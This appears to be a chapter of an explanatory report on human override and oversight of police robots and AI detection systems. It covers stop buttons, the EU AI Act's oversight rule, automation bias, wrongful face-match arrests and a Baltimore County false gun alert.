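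On many production lines a stop can simply cut the power, but a police robot may be holding someone. If its gripper needs power to open, cutting the power leaves the person's arm trapped. A two-legged robot might also fall on them. The standard requires that an emergency stop not impair any means of releasing trapped people. Designers can also use a controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. A police robot should probably open its gripper and back away before its motors switch off, and testers should press the stop button while the robot is holding a dummy.

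Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. When a system identifies someone remotely by a feature such as the face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can exempt the police from it.

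These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 may not cover the robot on the shopping street. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes some kinds of face matching and some tools for assessing evidence, but it doesn't clearly include software that decides whether an object is a gun. If the article does apply, a robot that nobody can stop would almost certainly violate it. A sealed robot with a stop button might comply, depending on who is near enough to press it, but an officer three streets away who can't see the robot can hardly oversee it effectively.

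### When the link fails

When a connected robot loses its link, it is in much the same position as one without a radio, so its designers also have to choose what it does then. Drone makers have had to solve this problem because most drones cannot simply switch off in mid-air. The EU's product rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable method to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people.

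If a patrol robot can't be reached, it would be better for it to lose only its power to use force. It could keep patrolling, recording and talking to people, and a burglar who jammed its signal would gain only the knowledge that it wouldn't grab him. Standing still is an easier option, but it would let a burglar with a jammer disable the robot outside a shop.

A robot that never had a link could instead give up the use of force when, for example, its camera is dirty or two of its sensors disagree.

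### Who may press the button

A remote operator is the obvious choice because the police can train her and hold her to rules, but she may have too much to watch. Isaacs and colleagues cite a prediction that one officer could supervise dozens of robots. Suppose a police force has 40 robots, and each makes 12 stops during a 16-hour day, for a total of 30 stops an hour. If each stop lasts three minutes, every hour contains 90 minutes of stops. An operator watching one stop at a time would miss at least a third of that, even if she never looked away. With enough operators to watch every stop, it would still be unclear how well they catch the machine's mistakes.

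An officer beside the robot sees more and can act faster, but then the robot saves no police time. New York's subway robot had the same drawback, since its chaperones were there to recharge or protect it, according to The Star's *This robot helper failed to win over the NYPD* (2024).

The person the robot has stopped is close by and has the strongest reason to press the button, but he can't reach it while lying face down. A bystander may have seen what the camera missed, but she may also be the suspect's friend or a teenager who presses the button out of boredom.

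A button that let anyone switch off the robot would help guilty and innocent people alike. In the earlier invented example, the robot gave 1,094 orders, 95 to people with guns and 999 to people with harmless objects. The button would let the 999 protect themselves, but it would also let the 95 walk away. If only the police could use it, the 999 would have to wait for an officer.

A reasonable compromise is to give the public a button that makes the robot let go, move back a few metres and keep its cameras on the person it was holding. Only a police key would switch the robot off completely. Some armed suspects would escape this way, though probably fewer than it seems, because they could shoot the robot even if there were no button. Railways let any passenger pull the emergency alarm and punish people who pull it for fun. A legislature could do the same, as long as it didn't punish people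 who pressed the button because they honestly thought the robot had made a mistake.

### The button in Huntington Park

The button also has to work, and the public has already had one bad experience with a police robot's. In June 2019, police in Huntington Park, California, put a Knightscope K5 robot marked "POLICE" in Salt Lake Park. When a fight broke out in the car park, Cogo Guebara pressed the robot's emergency alert button several times. The robot told her to step aside and continued along its programmed path, occasionally reminding people to keep the park clean. Somebody else had to call 911, and fifteen minutes later a woman who had been in the fight left on a stretcher with a bleeding cut on her head.

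Gizmodo's *Useless Police Robot Fails to Call For Help When Needed* reports that the button did not yet connect to the police. Calls went to Knightscope, and the police could not see the robot's live video either. Guebara could hardly have guessed this. MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* reports that the police had told the city council the robot was "fully autonomous" and could tell a harmless passer-by from a potential criminal.

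Guebara wanted help and was not trying to stop the robot, so this was not a failed override. But anyone pressing a stop button that only sends a request to someone elsewhere would be in the same position. A stop button should act directly on the robot's motors through its own circuit, so it works even if nobody answers and the main computer has crashed.

The city apparently fixed the problem. Knightscope states in *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020) that the button immediately reaches police dispatchers. The same post reproduces the police department's analysis for the city council, in which the department said the robot was operating "at full capacity" from June to December 2019, although for at least part of that period pressing its button did not reach the police. The department listed requests for help through the button among the activity it reviewed, but gave no count of them.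 It reported that arrests rose from 11 to 14, which is the 27 per cent increase that the company still advertises.

The incident did not end the robot's career. Knightscope later announced that the police had renewed its contract for a sixth year.

### Fifteen seconds on the shopping street

Suppose the robot on the shopping street has no radio but has a stop button on its back, and that it treats people as resisting if they have not lain down within ten seconds of its order. The timings that follow are invented.

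Before the patrol begins, the council can still forbid the robot to touch anybody, which would prevent everything that follows except the order.

The man on the shopping street takes out his phone, and within a second the robot classifies it as a handgun and tells him to lie down. No operator looks at the picture, as one would if the robot had a link and needed approval for such an order. That kind of check can work, as it did in Chula Vista, California, where police sent a drone after someone reported a man waving a gun. Isaacs and colleagues report that the drone's operator saw that the object was a lighter and told the officers on their way that the man was unarmed.

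By the fourth second, the man is holding up the phone and the bystander is shouting that she saw the screen. Pressing the stop button is now the only useful way to intervene, and seven seconds remain before the robot reaches for the man's arm. The bystander, perhaps five metres away, has to know that the button exists, believe that she may press it, and walk up behind a machine that has just ordered a man to the ground. An officer who had practised could do this in four seconds, but most people would still be looking for the button after seven.

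In the thirteenth second the machine pulls him down, and his wrist breaks. The button is still worth pressing because it can release him and prevent another injury.

Officers would arrive much too late. In Chula Vista, police on the ground took an average of 6.3 minutes to reach life-threatening calls, while drones took 3.9. An officer who arrives after six minutes can reverse the detention and let the man go to hospital. Engineers can adjust the model the following month, which may help the next man with a dark phone.

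If the robot had waited 30 seconds instead of ten, the bystander would have had 27 seconds to find the button instead of seven. The longer wait and the button therefore work much better together than either does alone.

### Defending oneself against a robot

If nobody presses the button, the man may try to break free. The law is less clear than it should be about whether he is allowed to. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* applies American law to ground robots and sets out two main conditions for self-defense. A person must reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, and the response must be proportionate to the threat. The belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong.

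The second condition is much easier to meet against a robot than against a person, because a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself. Someone might have a defence for wrecking a robot to avoid a bruised arm, but not for killing an officer to avoid one. The paper also argues that courts should accept fear of robots more readily, since most people don't know how robots behave. In its main example, a robot keeps its distance behind a tired pedestrian at night, then speeds up to pass her. She thinks it is stalking her and might be justified in hitting it, even though its behaviour was meant to be considerate.

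The man with the phone couldn't claim self-defence if he came back the next day and smashed the robot with a hammer, because the harm would no longer be imminent. He also couldn't claim it if he smashed the robot just for filming him, since American courts have not accepted an invasion of privacy as grounds for self-defence.

A robot with police powers is a harder case than the delivery and security robots in the paper. Many American states forbid people to resist an arrest by force even if the arrest is unlawful, and a prosecutor could argue for the same rule when a robot makes the arrest. But an important reason for the rule is that struggles between suspects and officers get people hurt. A struggle with a robot endangers no officer, so the case for the rule is weaker, although someone who shoots at a robot can still hit a bystander.

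For similar reasons, the robot should not fight back to protect itself. Isaacs and colleagues point out that police may be justified in using force against someone who fires at officers, but hardly against someone who fires at a robot. If the man kicks the robot to free his arm, its software must not treat the kick as proof that he is dangerous.

People and robots also lack shared signals for ending a fight. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* describes an American case in which a man kicked another and then stepped back. Stepping back showed that he was withdrawing, so he regained the right to defend himself when the other man attacked him with a knife. A robot might not register such a step. The paper recommends that robot companies publicly promise to put people's physical well-being before the robot's in any physical conflict. A police force could print that promise next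 to the stop button.

Self-defence is a poor substitute for an override button, because a frail woman of eighty can't break the robot's grip as a strong young man might. Officers who arrive during the struggle might also see only a suspect, reportedly armed, destroying police property.

### Whether a machine should decide to use force

Many critics would not let machines decide to use force at all. In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) examines what it would take to build a police robot that uses violent or lethal force. He reads international standards as requiring that force be necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, and that police use it discriminately, proportionately and with accountability to the public.

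Asaro argues that meeting these standards takes social judgement. To recognise a threat, a robot must not only recognise a weapon but also work out what the person intends. A man reaching into his pocket may be going for a gun or for the identification that an officer has just told him to produce. Police have shot people over toy guns in playgrounds and even in a shop's toy section. Asaro doubted in 2016 that a neural network would tell toy guns from real ones better than people do. Image recognition has improved much since then, so that part of the argument may not last. Intentions are harder to judge, partly because what counts as threatening depends on the place. In some American states, for example, a man may lawfully carry a rifle down the street.

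Asaro's summary of the standards is too strict in one respect. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which he relies on, generally require a threat of death or serious injury before an officer fires a gun. For force in general, they require officers to try non-violent means first where possible, and then to act with restraint and in proportion. A robot could therefore satisfy the principles by holding a suspect's arm in a case where shooting him would violate them. It would still have to judge necessity and proportion, and a sealed robot would have to do so without human input.

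Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, thought the case against fully autonomous force was even stronger in policing than in war, because police officers have a duty to protect the public and human rights law requires a more personal judgement from them than the laws of war require from soldiers. Better cameras can't answer this argument. In a later article about war, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he considers whether human rights might sometimes favour autonomous weapons, and concludes that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy over force even then.

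Sharkey (2018) discusses several competing accounts of dignity. The one that best fits the shopping street case is roughly that nobody should suffer force merely for falling into a category. The robot hurts the man because his image resembled images labelled "gun". No one considered him as an individual or was in a position to spare him. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* discusses a duty under human rights law to decide each use of force individually, and Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, links human control to the importance of choice.

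One reply is that human judgement often fails the people it is supposed to protect. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle, after an officer had struck him, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. This close human scrutiny did not help King. Asaro answers that existing police practice is a terrifyingly low standard for a machine to meet, which is true, but it is also the standard that people on the street face now.

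Others reply that robots would make force safer. Elizabeth Joh's *Policing Police Robots* suggests that suspects may be less likely to be injured if robots help with arrests and searches. A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, argues that a robot that can carry a bomb can usually carry tear gas instead. As with the drones in Mountain View, these arguments apply at least as well when a human makes the decision remotely.

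Isaacs and colleagues warn that remote operators may find it easier to hurt a person they see only on a screen, and that sharing the decision among several people may weaken each one's sense of responsibility. They add that a calm group might also make better decisions, and they call for more study.

The hardest objection for Heyns to answer concerns the number of wrongful injuries. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters officers would wrongly injure ten people and robots would injure four. Keeping the decision with officers would then mean six more injuries, and someone who wants to avoid a broken wrist may not care whether a human considered him individually. This objection seems right for mild force but weaker for killing, because the victim can never contest the decision and many people would find it repugnant for a machine to decide, even if it made fewer mistakes.

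But nobody has such figures for any police robot, and a police force that wants one should have to produce them. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, calls for a moratorium on robots that use force, lethal or less-lethal. It argues that legal protections for police and weak oversight make such robots too risky for now, and that researchers know too little about their effects. Better laws and more research could remove both reasons, but Heyns's objection would remain.

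### Suspending a faulty fleet

A robot can injure someone in seconds, but a software fault shared by many robots can go on harming people for weeks. The police force in the earlier example has 40 robots that each make 12 stops a day, or 480 in total. Suppose the police discover that a fault makes 2 per cent of these stops wrongful, or 9.6 a day. Nobody can change the model remotely, and it takes 14 days to bring the robots in and install a corrected version. If all 40 stayed on patrol until the last day, they would make about 134 more wrongful stops.

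The police can prevent most of these stops without changing the model, because a suspended robot makes no stops. The number they prevent depends on how quickly they can reach the machines.

| How the police suspend the fleet | Further wrongful stops |
|---|---|
| They leave all 40 robots on patrol for 14 days | About 134 |
| One van collects five robots at the end of each day | About 43 |
| They stop renewing an authority that expires within 24 hours | Fewer than 10 |
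| Officers with keys switch off all 40, at a steady pace, over four hours | About 1 |

A remote stop signal would reduce the number to almost zero. Without one, the force needs to know where its robots are and to have enough officers with keys. A fixed route with fixed hours is also a safety measure, because officers then know where to look for a robot that has no radio to report its position.

Police have suspended faulty equipment this way. Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes a case in another Californian city, where someone had silently enabled a statewide search feature on 29 of the police's 30 cameras. Over more than a year, more than 250 agencies used it to run about 600,000 unauthorized searches. The police chief shut down all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and the city council voted to end the contract on 24 February. The chief could act three weeks before the council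 because shutting down the cameras required neither a software fix nor a decision about the contract. The case also shows a danger of equipment that is easy to adjust, since the harm came from a settings change that the public didn't know about.

Suspending all 40 robots would also stop them making about 470 justified stops a day, and the police would have to do without those stops or send officers. If officers took over all 480 daily stops and were wrong in 3 per cent of them, wrongful stops would rise from 9.6 to 14.4 a day. A commander should therefore ask what will replace the robots before suspending them. She might do better to suspend only their power to restrain people, if the designers have given that power a separate key. The robots could then go on patrolling while engineers worked on the fault.

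If the replacement doesn't work either, the force can withdraw the robots permanently. WOSU (2026) reports that Dublin, Ohio, did this when its pilot ended, returning its robot to the manufacturer.

All the figures in the table start from the day the police discover the fault. If they took two months to notice it, the robots would have made about 576 wrongful stops before anyone tried to override them.

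## Whether human override corrects mistakes

A person who can override a machine may miss its mistakes or reverse decisions that were right, so human override may leave the public worse off than the machine alone would.

### When checking adds mistakes

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A human checks all of them, corrects 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions. She removes 30 errors but adds 47.5, so the total rises from 50 to 67.5. If she wrongly reverses only 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she adds 19 errors and the total falls from 50 to 39.

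She adds as many errors as she removes when 950 × r = 0.6 × 50, where r is the share of sound decisions she wrongly reverses. This gives r = 30 ÷ 950, or about 3.2 per cent. A more accurate machine lowers this break-even rate because it gives her fewer errors to correct and more sound decisions she could wrongly reverse.

| Machine's errors in 1,000 decisions | Break-even rate of wrongful reversals, if the human corrects 60% of errors |
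|---|---|
| 200 | 15% |
| 50 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.06% |

The overseer who wrongly reverses 2 per cent of sound decisions reduces the total number of errors when the machine makes 50, but she would increase it if the machine made only ten in 1,000 decisions. She would correct six of the ten but introduce 19.8 new errors, for a total of 23.8. Accurate machines are also harder to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which describes workshops on designing oversight, notes that people find it very difficult to detect the errors of a system that is very good at its task. Someone who has just seen 200 correct decisions in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

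The reviewer can do nearly as well by intervening less. If she steps in only when she is almost certain, she might correct just 30 per cent of the 50 errors but wrongly reverse only 0.5 per cent of the sound decisions. That would leave 39.75 errors, about as many as when she corrected 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reversed 2 per cent of the sound decisions.

The effect of an override also depends on which decisions the operator checks. Suppose an operator linked to a patrol robot checks only its orders to lie down. In the earlier invented example, 999 of the 1,094 orders went to people with harmless objects and 95 to people with guns. An operator who cancels 60 per cent of the mistaken orders and 5 per cent of the correct ones would spare about 599 people and let about five armed people go. The same rates made things worse in the first example, but here she prevents far more errors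 than she causes, because most of the decisions she sees are wrong. A council would prefer the robot without her only if it considered one missed gun worse than about 126 mistaken orders.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. An arrest in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 shows how strong it can be. A casino's facial recognition system matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in a different name, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer phoned his sergeant about the discrepancy, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest and check the man's fingerprints. The officer replied that he suspected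 Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

The officer had plenty of time and was holding a government licence that would have corrected the mistake, but he explained it away because he trusted the software more.

Experiments suggest that people who make the final decision often do worse than the machine they are checking. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to assess defendants awaiting trial and gave some participants an algorithm's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that participants who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but were still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), however, reports that the score did not improve accuracy.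 Both report that the score affected Black and white defendants differently in some circumstances.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, so even experts can evidently be misled.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice because it comes from a machine, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants classified images and then saw recommendations from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers warned them beforehand that the AI might miss images that look easy to a human, because earlier research had shown that people can overreact to a single poor recommendation. An operator whose robot once mistook an umbrella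 for a rifle might later cancel a correct warning.

People do not always rely heavily on a machine's advice. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Neither figure shows whether people trusted the machine too much or too little, because that depends on how often the advice was right.

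Overrides can also bring back the prejudice that a machine was supposed to remove. According to the same review, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a convicted person's race helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and that Black people received longer sentences.

Time pressure probably makes both tendencies worse. An overseer who has no time to look at the picture relies on her existing opinion of the machine. She lets its decision stand if it has been right all week, and cancels it if the machine made an embarrassing mistake yesterday. Suppose the machine gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. With half a minute for each decision, she corrects 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of the sound decisions. With three seconds, she corrects 40 per cent and wrongly reverses 4 per cent. The number of wrong decisions remaining after her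 review would rise from 39 to 68.

Missing information does similar damage. If the operator sees only the robot's camera image, a phone in shadow may fool her as easily as it fooled the software. If she cannot tell which of the software's judgements are unreliable, she has to trust all of them or doubt all of them. *Man and machine* reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, and additional information may explain why. A model of these judges' decisions became more accurate when researchers gave it extra information, which suggests that the judges were using that information well. The same information made it harder to predict the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

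### How police check face matches

Facial recognition has the longest public record of failed human checks of any police technology. A short search found no controlled study of how well officers check its matches, so the evidence is mostly cases of wrongful arrest. These cases cannot show how often checks fail, because correctly rejected matches do not lead to lawsuits.

The American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 people whom American police have arrested since 2019 after software wrongly matched them to a suspect, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). One was Jalil Richardson. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, was looking for a man who had sold a stolen car, and its software rated Richardson an 85 per cent match. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and his time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 33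 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told reporters he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The police carried out a second check by showing photographs to the witness and his brother, but this check was not independent of the software's match. The software picks someone who looks like the culprit, so an innocent man it picks will resemble the culprit too. The police then place his photograph among pictures of similar-looking people. A witness who compares them with his memory of the culprit has a good chance of choosing the same man.

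In another Jacksonville case, the software matched the right face but police arrested the wrong man. Someone took photographs of a supermarket assistant manager from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Officers used facial recognition to identify the man and arrested him. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that a judge signed the warrant and prosecutors pursued the charges, although nobody had done the basic detective work that would have led to the impostor. Even a perfect check of the face match would not have exposed the mistake, which was to assume that the man in the photographs had sent them.

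Review by an officer, a prosecutor and a judge gives less protection if all three rely on the same match, because they will tend to miss the same errors. If each missed 40 per cent of errors and they checked independently, only 6.4 per cent would get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Relying on the same match could keep the figure close to 40 per cent.

Rules against relying on a match alone already exist, and officers sometimes ignore them. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective accused of arresting Alain Vizcay Osorio solely because of a face match. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the detective's department already treated matches only as leads.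 Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque. Angela Lipps spent months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, until her bank records showed that she had been buying cigarettes at home in Tennessee at the time. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* says the officer in charge had apparently compared the match only with her social media and driving licence photograph. Before making an arrest in either case, investigators could have looked for evidence of where the suspect had been at the time of the fraud.

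*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a good test for these cases. An officer should imagine that the software had never suggested anybody and ask what reliable evidence would still connect the suspect to the crime. In Richardson's case, there would have been almost none.

The same article reports that in a 2026 trial in Western Australia, police cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and raised 209 alerts, of which eight, or 3.8 per cent, were wrong. The police give the error rate as 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned, but the rate per alert matters more here because officers act on alerts. An officer who caught 60 per cent of the wrong alerts would make as many errors as he corrected if he also dismissed 2.4 per cent of the 201 correct ones. He should be able to do better than that by asking for identification, which gives him information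 the camera lacks. The Reno officer had that information too, so the police also have to train officers to believe it. Western Australia's rule that a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest should help.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

An override can also fail after a human has made the right decision. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen and his friends were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a ride home after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert, a system that searches the school district's camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly armed.

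According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, people at the company looked at the image first, thought it closely resembled someone holding a gun, and forwarded it to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline that begins with the alert at 7.04 p.m. By 7.06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed the alert and cancelled it. Under the district's rules, the cancellation should have ended the response. Other staff received alerts and cancellations only for their information.

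At 7.17 the principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7.23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". More officers came, pointed their guns at the teenagers, ordered them to their knees and handcuffed them, but found only the Doritos bag. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Allen told a television station he had wondered whether he was about to die.

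Maryland's Inspector General for Education later investigated. The Banner reports that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Smith had opened it from a text message on her phone, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in could overlook the cancellation notice. Smith said she noticed the notice only after speaking with police, who told her officers had already cleared the school grounds. The district claimed it had trained principals in person, but it produced no attendance records.

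Allen and three friends sued the district, the county, its police and Omnilert on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises their complaint, which says the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. It alleges that Smith took a screenshot from the original alert and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says that Smith overrode the cancellation, while the inspector general says she missed it. No court has decided which account is correct, and the remedy depends on the answer. The district needs cancellation messages that people cannot miss if Smith missed this one, or a rule about who may overrule a cancellation if she disagreed with it.

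By the time the officers set out, the machine's guess had become a report from a principal and a police colleague. Neither had added any evidence, but their involvement made the report sound more credible. Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that, according to a lawyer for the students, all the officers had a photograph of the boy with the bag. The suit alleges that they did not look at it before drawing their guns. If both claims are true, the officers missed the last chance to correct the mistake.

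The confidence rating may have made matters worse. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts had required anyone to contact the police, but a principal who reads "90 per cent" could reasonably think that nine in ten such alerts involve a real gun. The district could have printed the inspector general's figure next to the rating.

### Making the override reach those who act

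In Baltimore County, three people decided correctly within two minutes, but the police came anyway because the cancellation did not reach everyone who could send officers. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its system sent the cancellation as another message, which left the original alert open for someone to forward. A cancellation would be safer if it changed the alert itself, so that anyone who opened the link saw the word "canceled" covering the image. A police dispatcher could also check the alert's status before sending armed officers, and again while they were on their way.

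Sending the alert to fewer people would help too. Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, uses the same software but sends possible weapon alerts only to its security team, whose director told The Banner that "principals are not security experts". But if the team wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun, nobody else can object.

On the shopping street, a stop button that acts directly on the robot's motors avoids the problem of unread messages. But it stops only one robot, and the police force may have 40 running the same software. A man freed by a bystander could walk round the corner, take out the same phone and be stopped by another robot. If the robots have no radio, nobody can send the second one a correction.

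Reviewers also cannot correct a mistake that the machine never shows them. Omnilert's surveillance system did not detect the handgun that a student used to kill a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes the company's chief executive as saying the weapon was not visible to the cameras. Whatever the reason, there was no alert for a human to review. A police force that relies on a robot to spot guns therefore needs officers or members of the public who can report guns themselves.

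### Does an override make people trust the machine?

People might trust a machine more because a human can override it, whether or not the human corrects its mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) concluded that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This suggests that a police force might gain a lot of support by giving people very little control.

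The finding does not apply directly to the police because it concerns people deciding whether to use an algorithm that they could modify themselves. The man on the shopping street has not chosen to use the robot, and if anyone can override it, that person is probably a stranger. His willingness to be near the robot may depend on whether he trusts that stranger.

A short search found no policing study that compared trust in the same machine with and without an override. The surveys in which people ask for a human to make final decisions suggest that an override would raise trust, but researchers also need to find out whether that trust would be deserved. They could describe a robot that makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions to three groups. The first would read that nobody can override it, the second that an operator reduces the errors to 39, and the third that an operator increases them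 to 67.5. If the second and third groups both trusted the robot more than the first, people would be responding to the presence of a human, whether or not she reduced errors.

Green thinks governments already encourage this kind of misplaced trust. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he reviews the research and concludes that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. He thinks policies that require oversight anyway create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for harm. The overseer may then take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

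Officials in Baltimore County gave the public the kind of reassurance that worries Green. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that after the incident the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the gun detection system by saying that "humans have to verify" its alerts. By her description, police respond only after someone confirms a credible threat. In this case the designated reviewers had found no threat, but the police responded anyway. A parent who heard only her description would have trusted the safeguard more than it deserved.

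The same incident is also the best reply to Green, because the reviewers reached the right decision in less than two minutes. They were trained, checking alerts was their job, and they had authority to cancel. Nearly all the alerts they checked turned out not to need the police, so even a mediocre reviewer could prevent many mistakes. Green's conclusion seems right about people asked to approve an accurate machine's output with no better information than the machine has, but it is too pessimistic about a reviewer who can see something the machine missed.

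### Oversight that earns its trust

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out conditions for real oversight. The overseer has to know that she may override the machine, and her training should include cases where the machine is known to be wrong. She must be able to override it without harming her career, which is difficult if her managers judge her by how many cases she clears in an hour. When she decides, she also needs to see how confident the machine is, what drove its output and what its limits are.

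The order in which she sees the picture and the software's answer probably matters too. If the screen shows "handgun" before she has looked at the picture, she will tend to look for a handgun. She could instead record what she sees before seeing the software's answer, as the participants in the 2025 image experiment did. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a related experiment in which a policy determines case by case whether to show people the algorithm's prediction. Both methods take time, so they suit a detective checking a face match better than an operator watching a robot reach for someone's arm.

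A police force also has to measure whether its overseers help, which it could do by mixing staged cases with known answers into their normal work. Suppose that over a year an operator corrected 120 of 200 staged errors, or 60 per cent, and wrongly reversed 40 of 2,000 staged sound decisions, or 2 per cent. If the machine makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions, she would correct 30 of them and introduce 19 new ones, so she is useful. The force should spread the staged errors thinly, because an operator who meets a mistake every few minutes will be more alert than usual. It also needs many staged sound decisions. With only 100, the difference between a useful 2 per cent and a harmful 5 per cent is three decisions, which could easily be luck.

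The force would have to repeat the test because people's habits change. An operator who checks carefully in her first week may be approving everything by her thirtieth. Stevenson (2018), also cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier habits. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that follow people through repeated use of an algorithm.

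The bystander on the shopping street has the best information, but she has no training, no clear authority and only a few seconds. Even if the robot waited longer and carried a notice that anyone may press the button, the police would still need to test how well bystanders use it. They could stage the scene with volunteers who have never seen the robot, and count how many press the button in time when the object is a phone and how many press it when the object is a gun.

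## The right to have a human review the decision

Human review means that a person decides a case again after the machine's decision has taken effect. An override comes earlier and could, for example, stop a police robot before it pulls a man down. A review might take place the next morning, when an officer can watch the recording and nobody is in danger.

Review also differs from explanation and compensation because it can overturn the decision. Suppose a speed camera fines a woman who was driving within the limit. A letter giving the camera's reading of 41 miles per hour would explain the fine, and a cheque for the wages she lost while disputing it would compensate her, but she would still owe the fine unless a review cancelled it.

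Traffic cameras are the best working example because they enforce the law automatically and on a huge scale, and the public knows a good deal about their mistakes.

### How people check a camera's fines

Many speed cameras take two photographs a fraction of a second apart. If lines on the road mark known distances, a reviewer can work out the car's speed without the radar. A car that moves nine metres in half a second is travelling at 18 metres per second, or about 40 miles per hour. If the car is in the same place in both pictures, the radar reading must be wrong. In many places an officer or official looks at the pictures before a fine is sent, and a driver who objects can then take the case to an official, a tribunal or a court.

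This check failed in Baltimore. In 2012 The Baltimore Sun reported that a camera had recorded a car at 38 miles per hour in a 25 zone, although the pictures showed it standing at a red light. Maryland law required a police officer to sign each ticket, so the officer who approved this one had the pictures that cleared the driver. An officer who signs 1,000 tickets in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, which is enough to read a number plate but leaves little time to check the car's speed.

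The city stopped using the cameras in 2013. The Sun later obtained an unpublished audit that put the error rate for 2012 at more than 10 per cent. At roughly 700,000 tickets a year, that would mean about 70,000 mistaken tickets. A judge hearing a driver's appeal could cancel that ticket but had little reason to look at others from the same camera.

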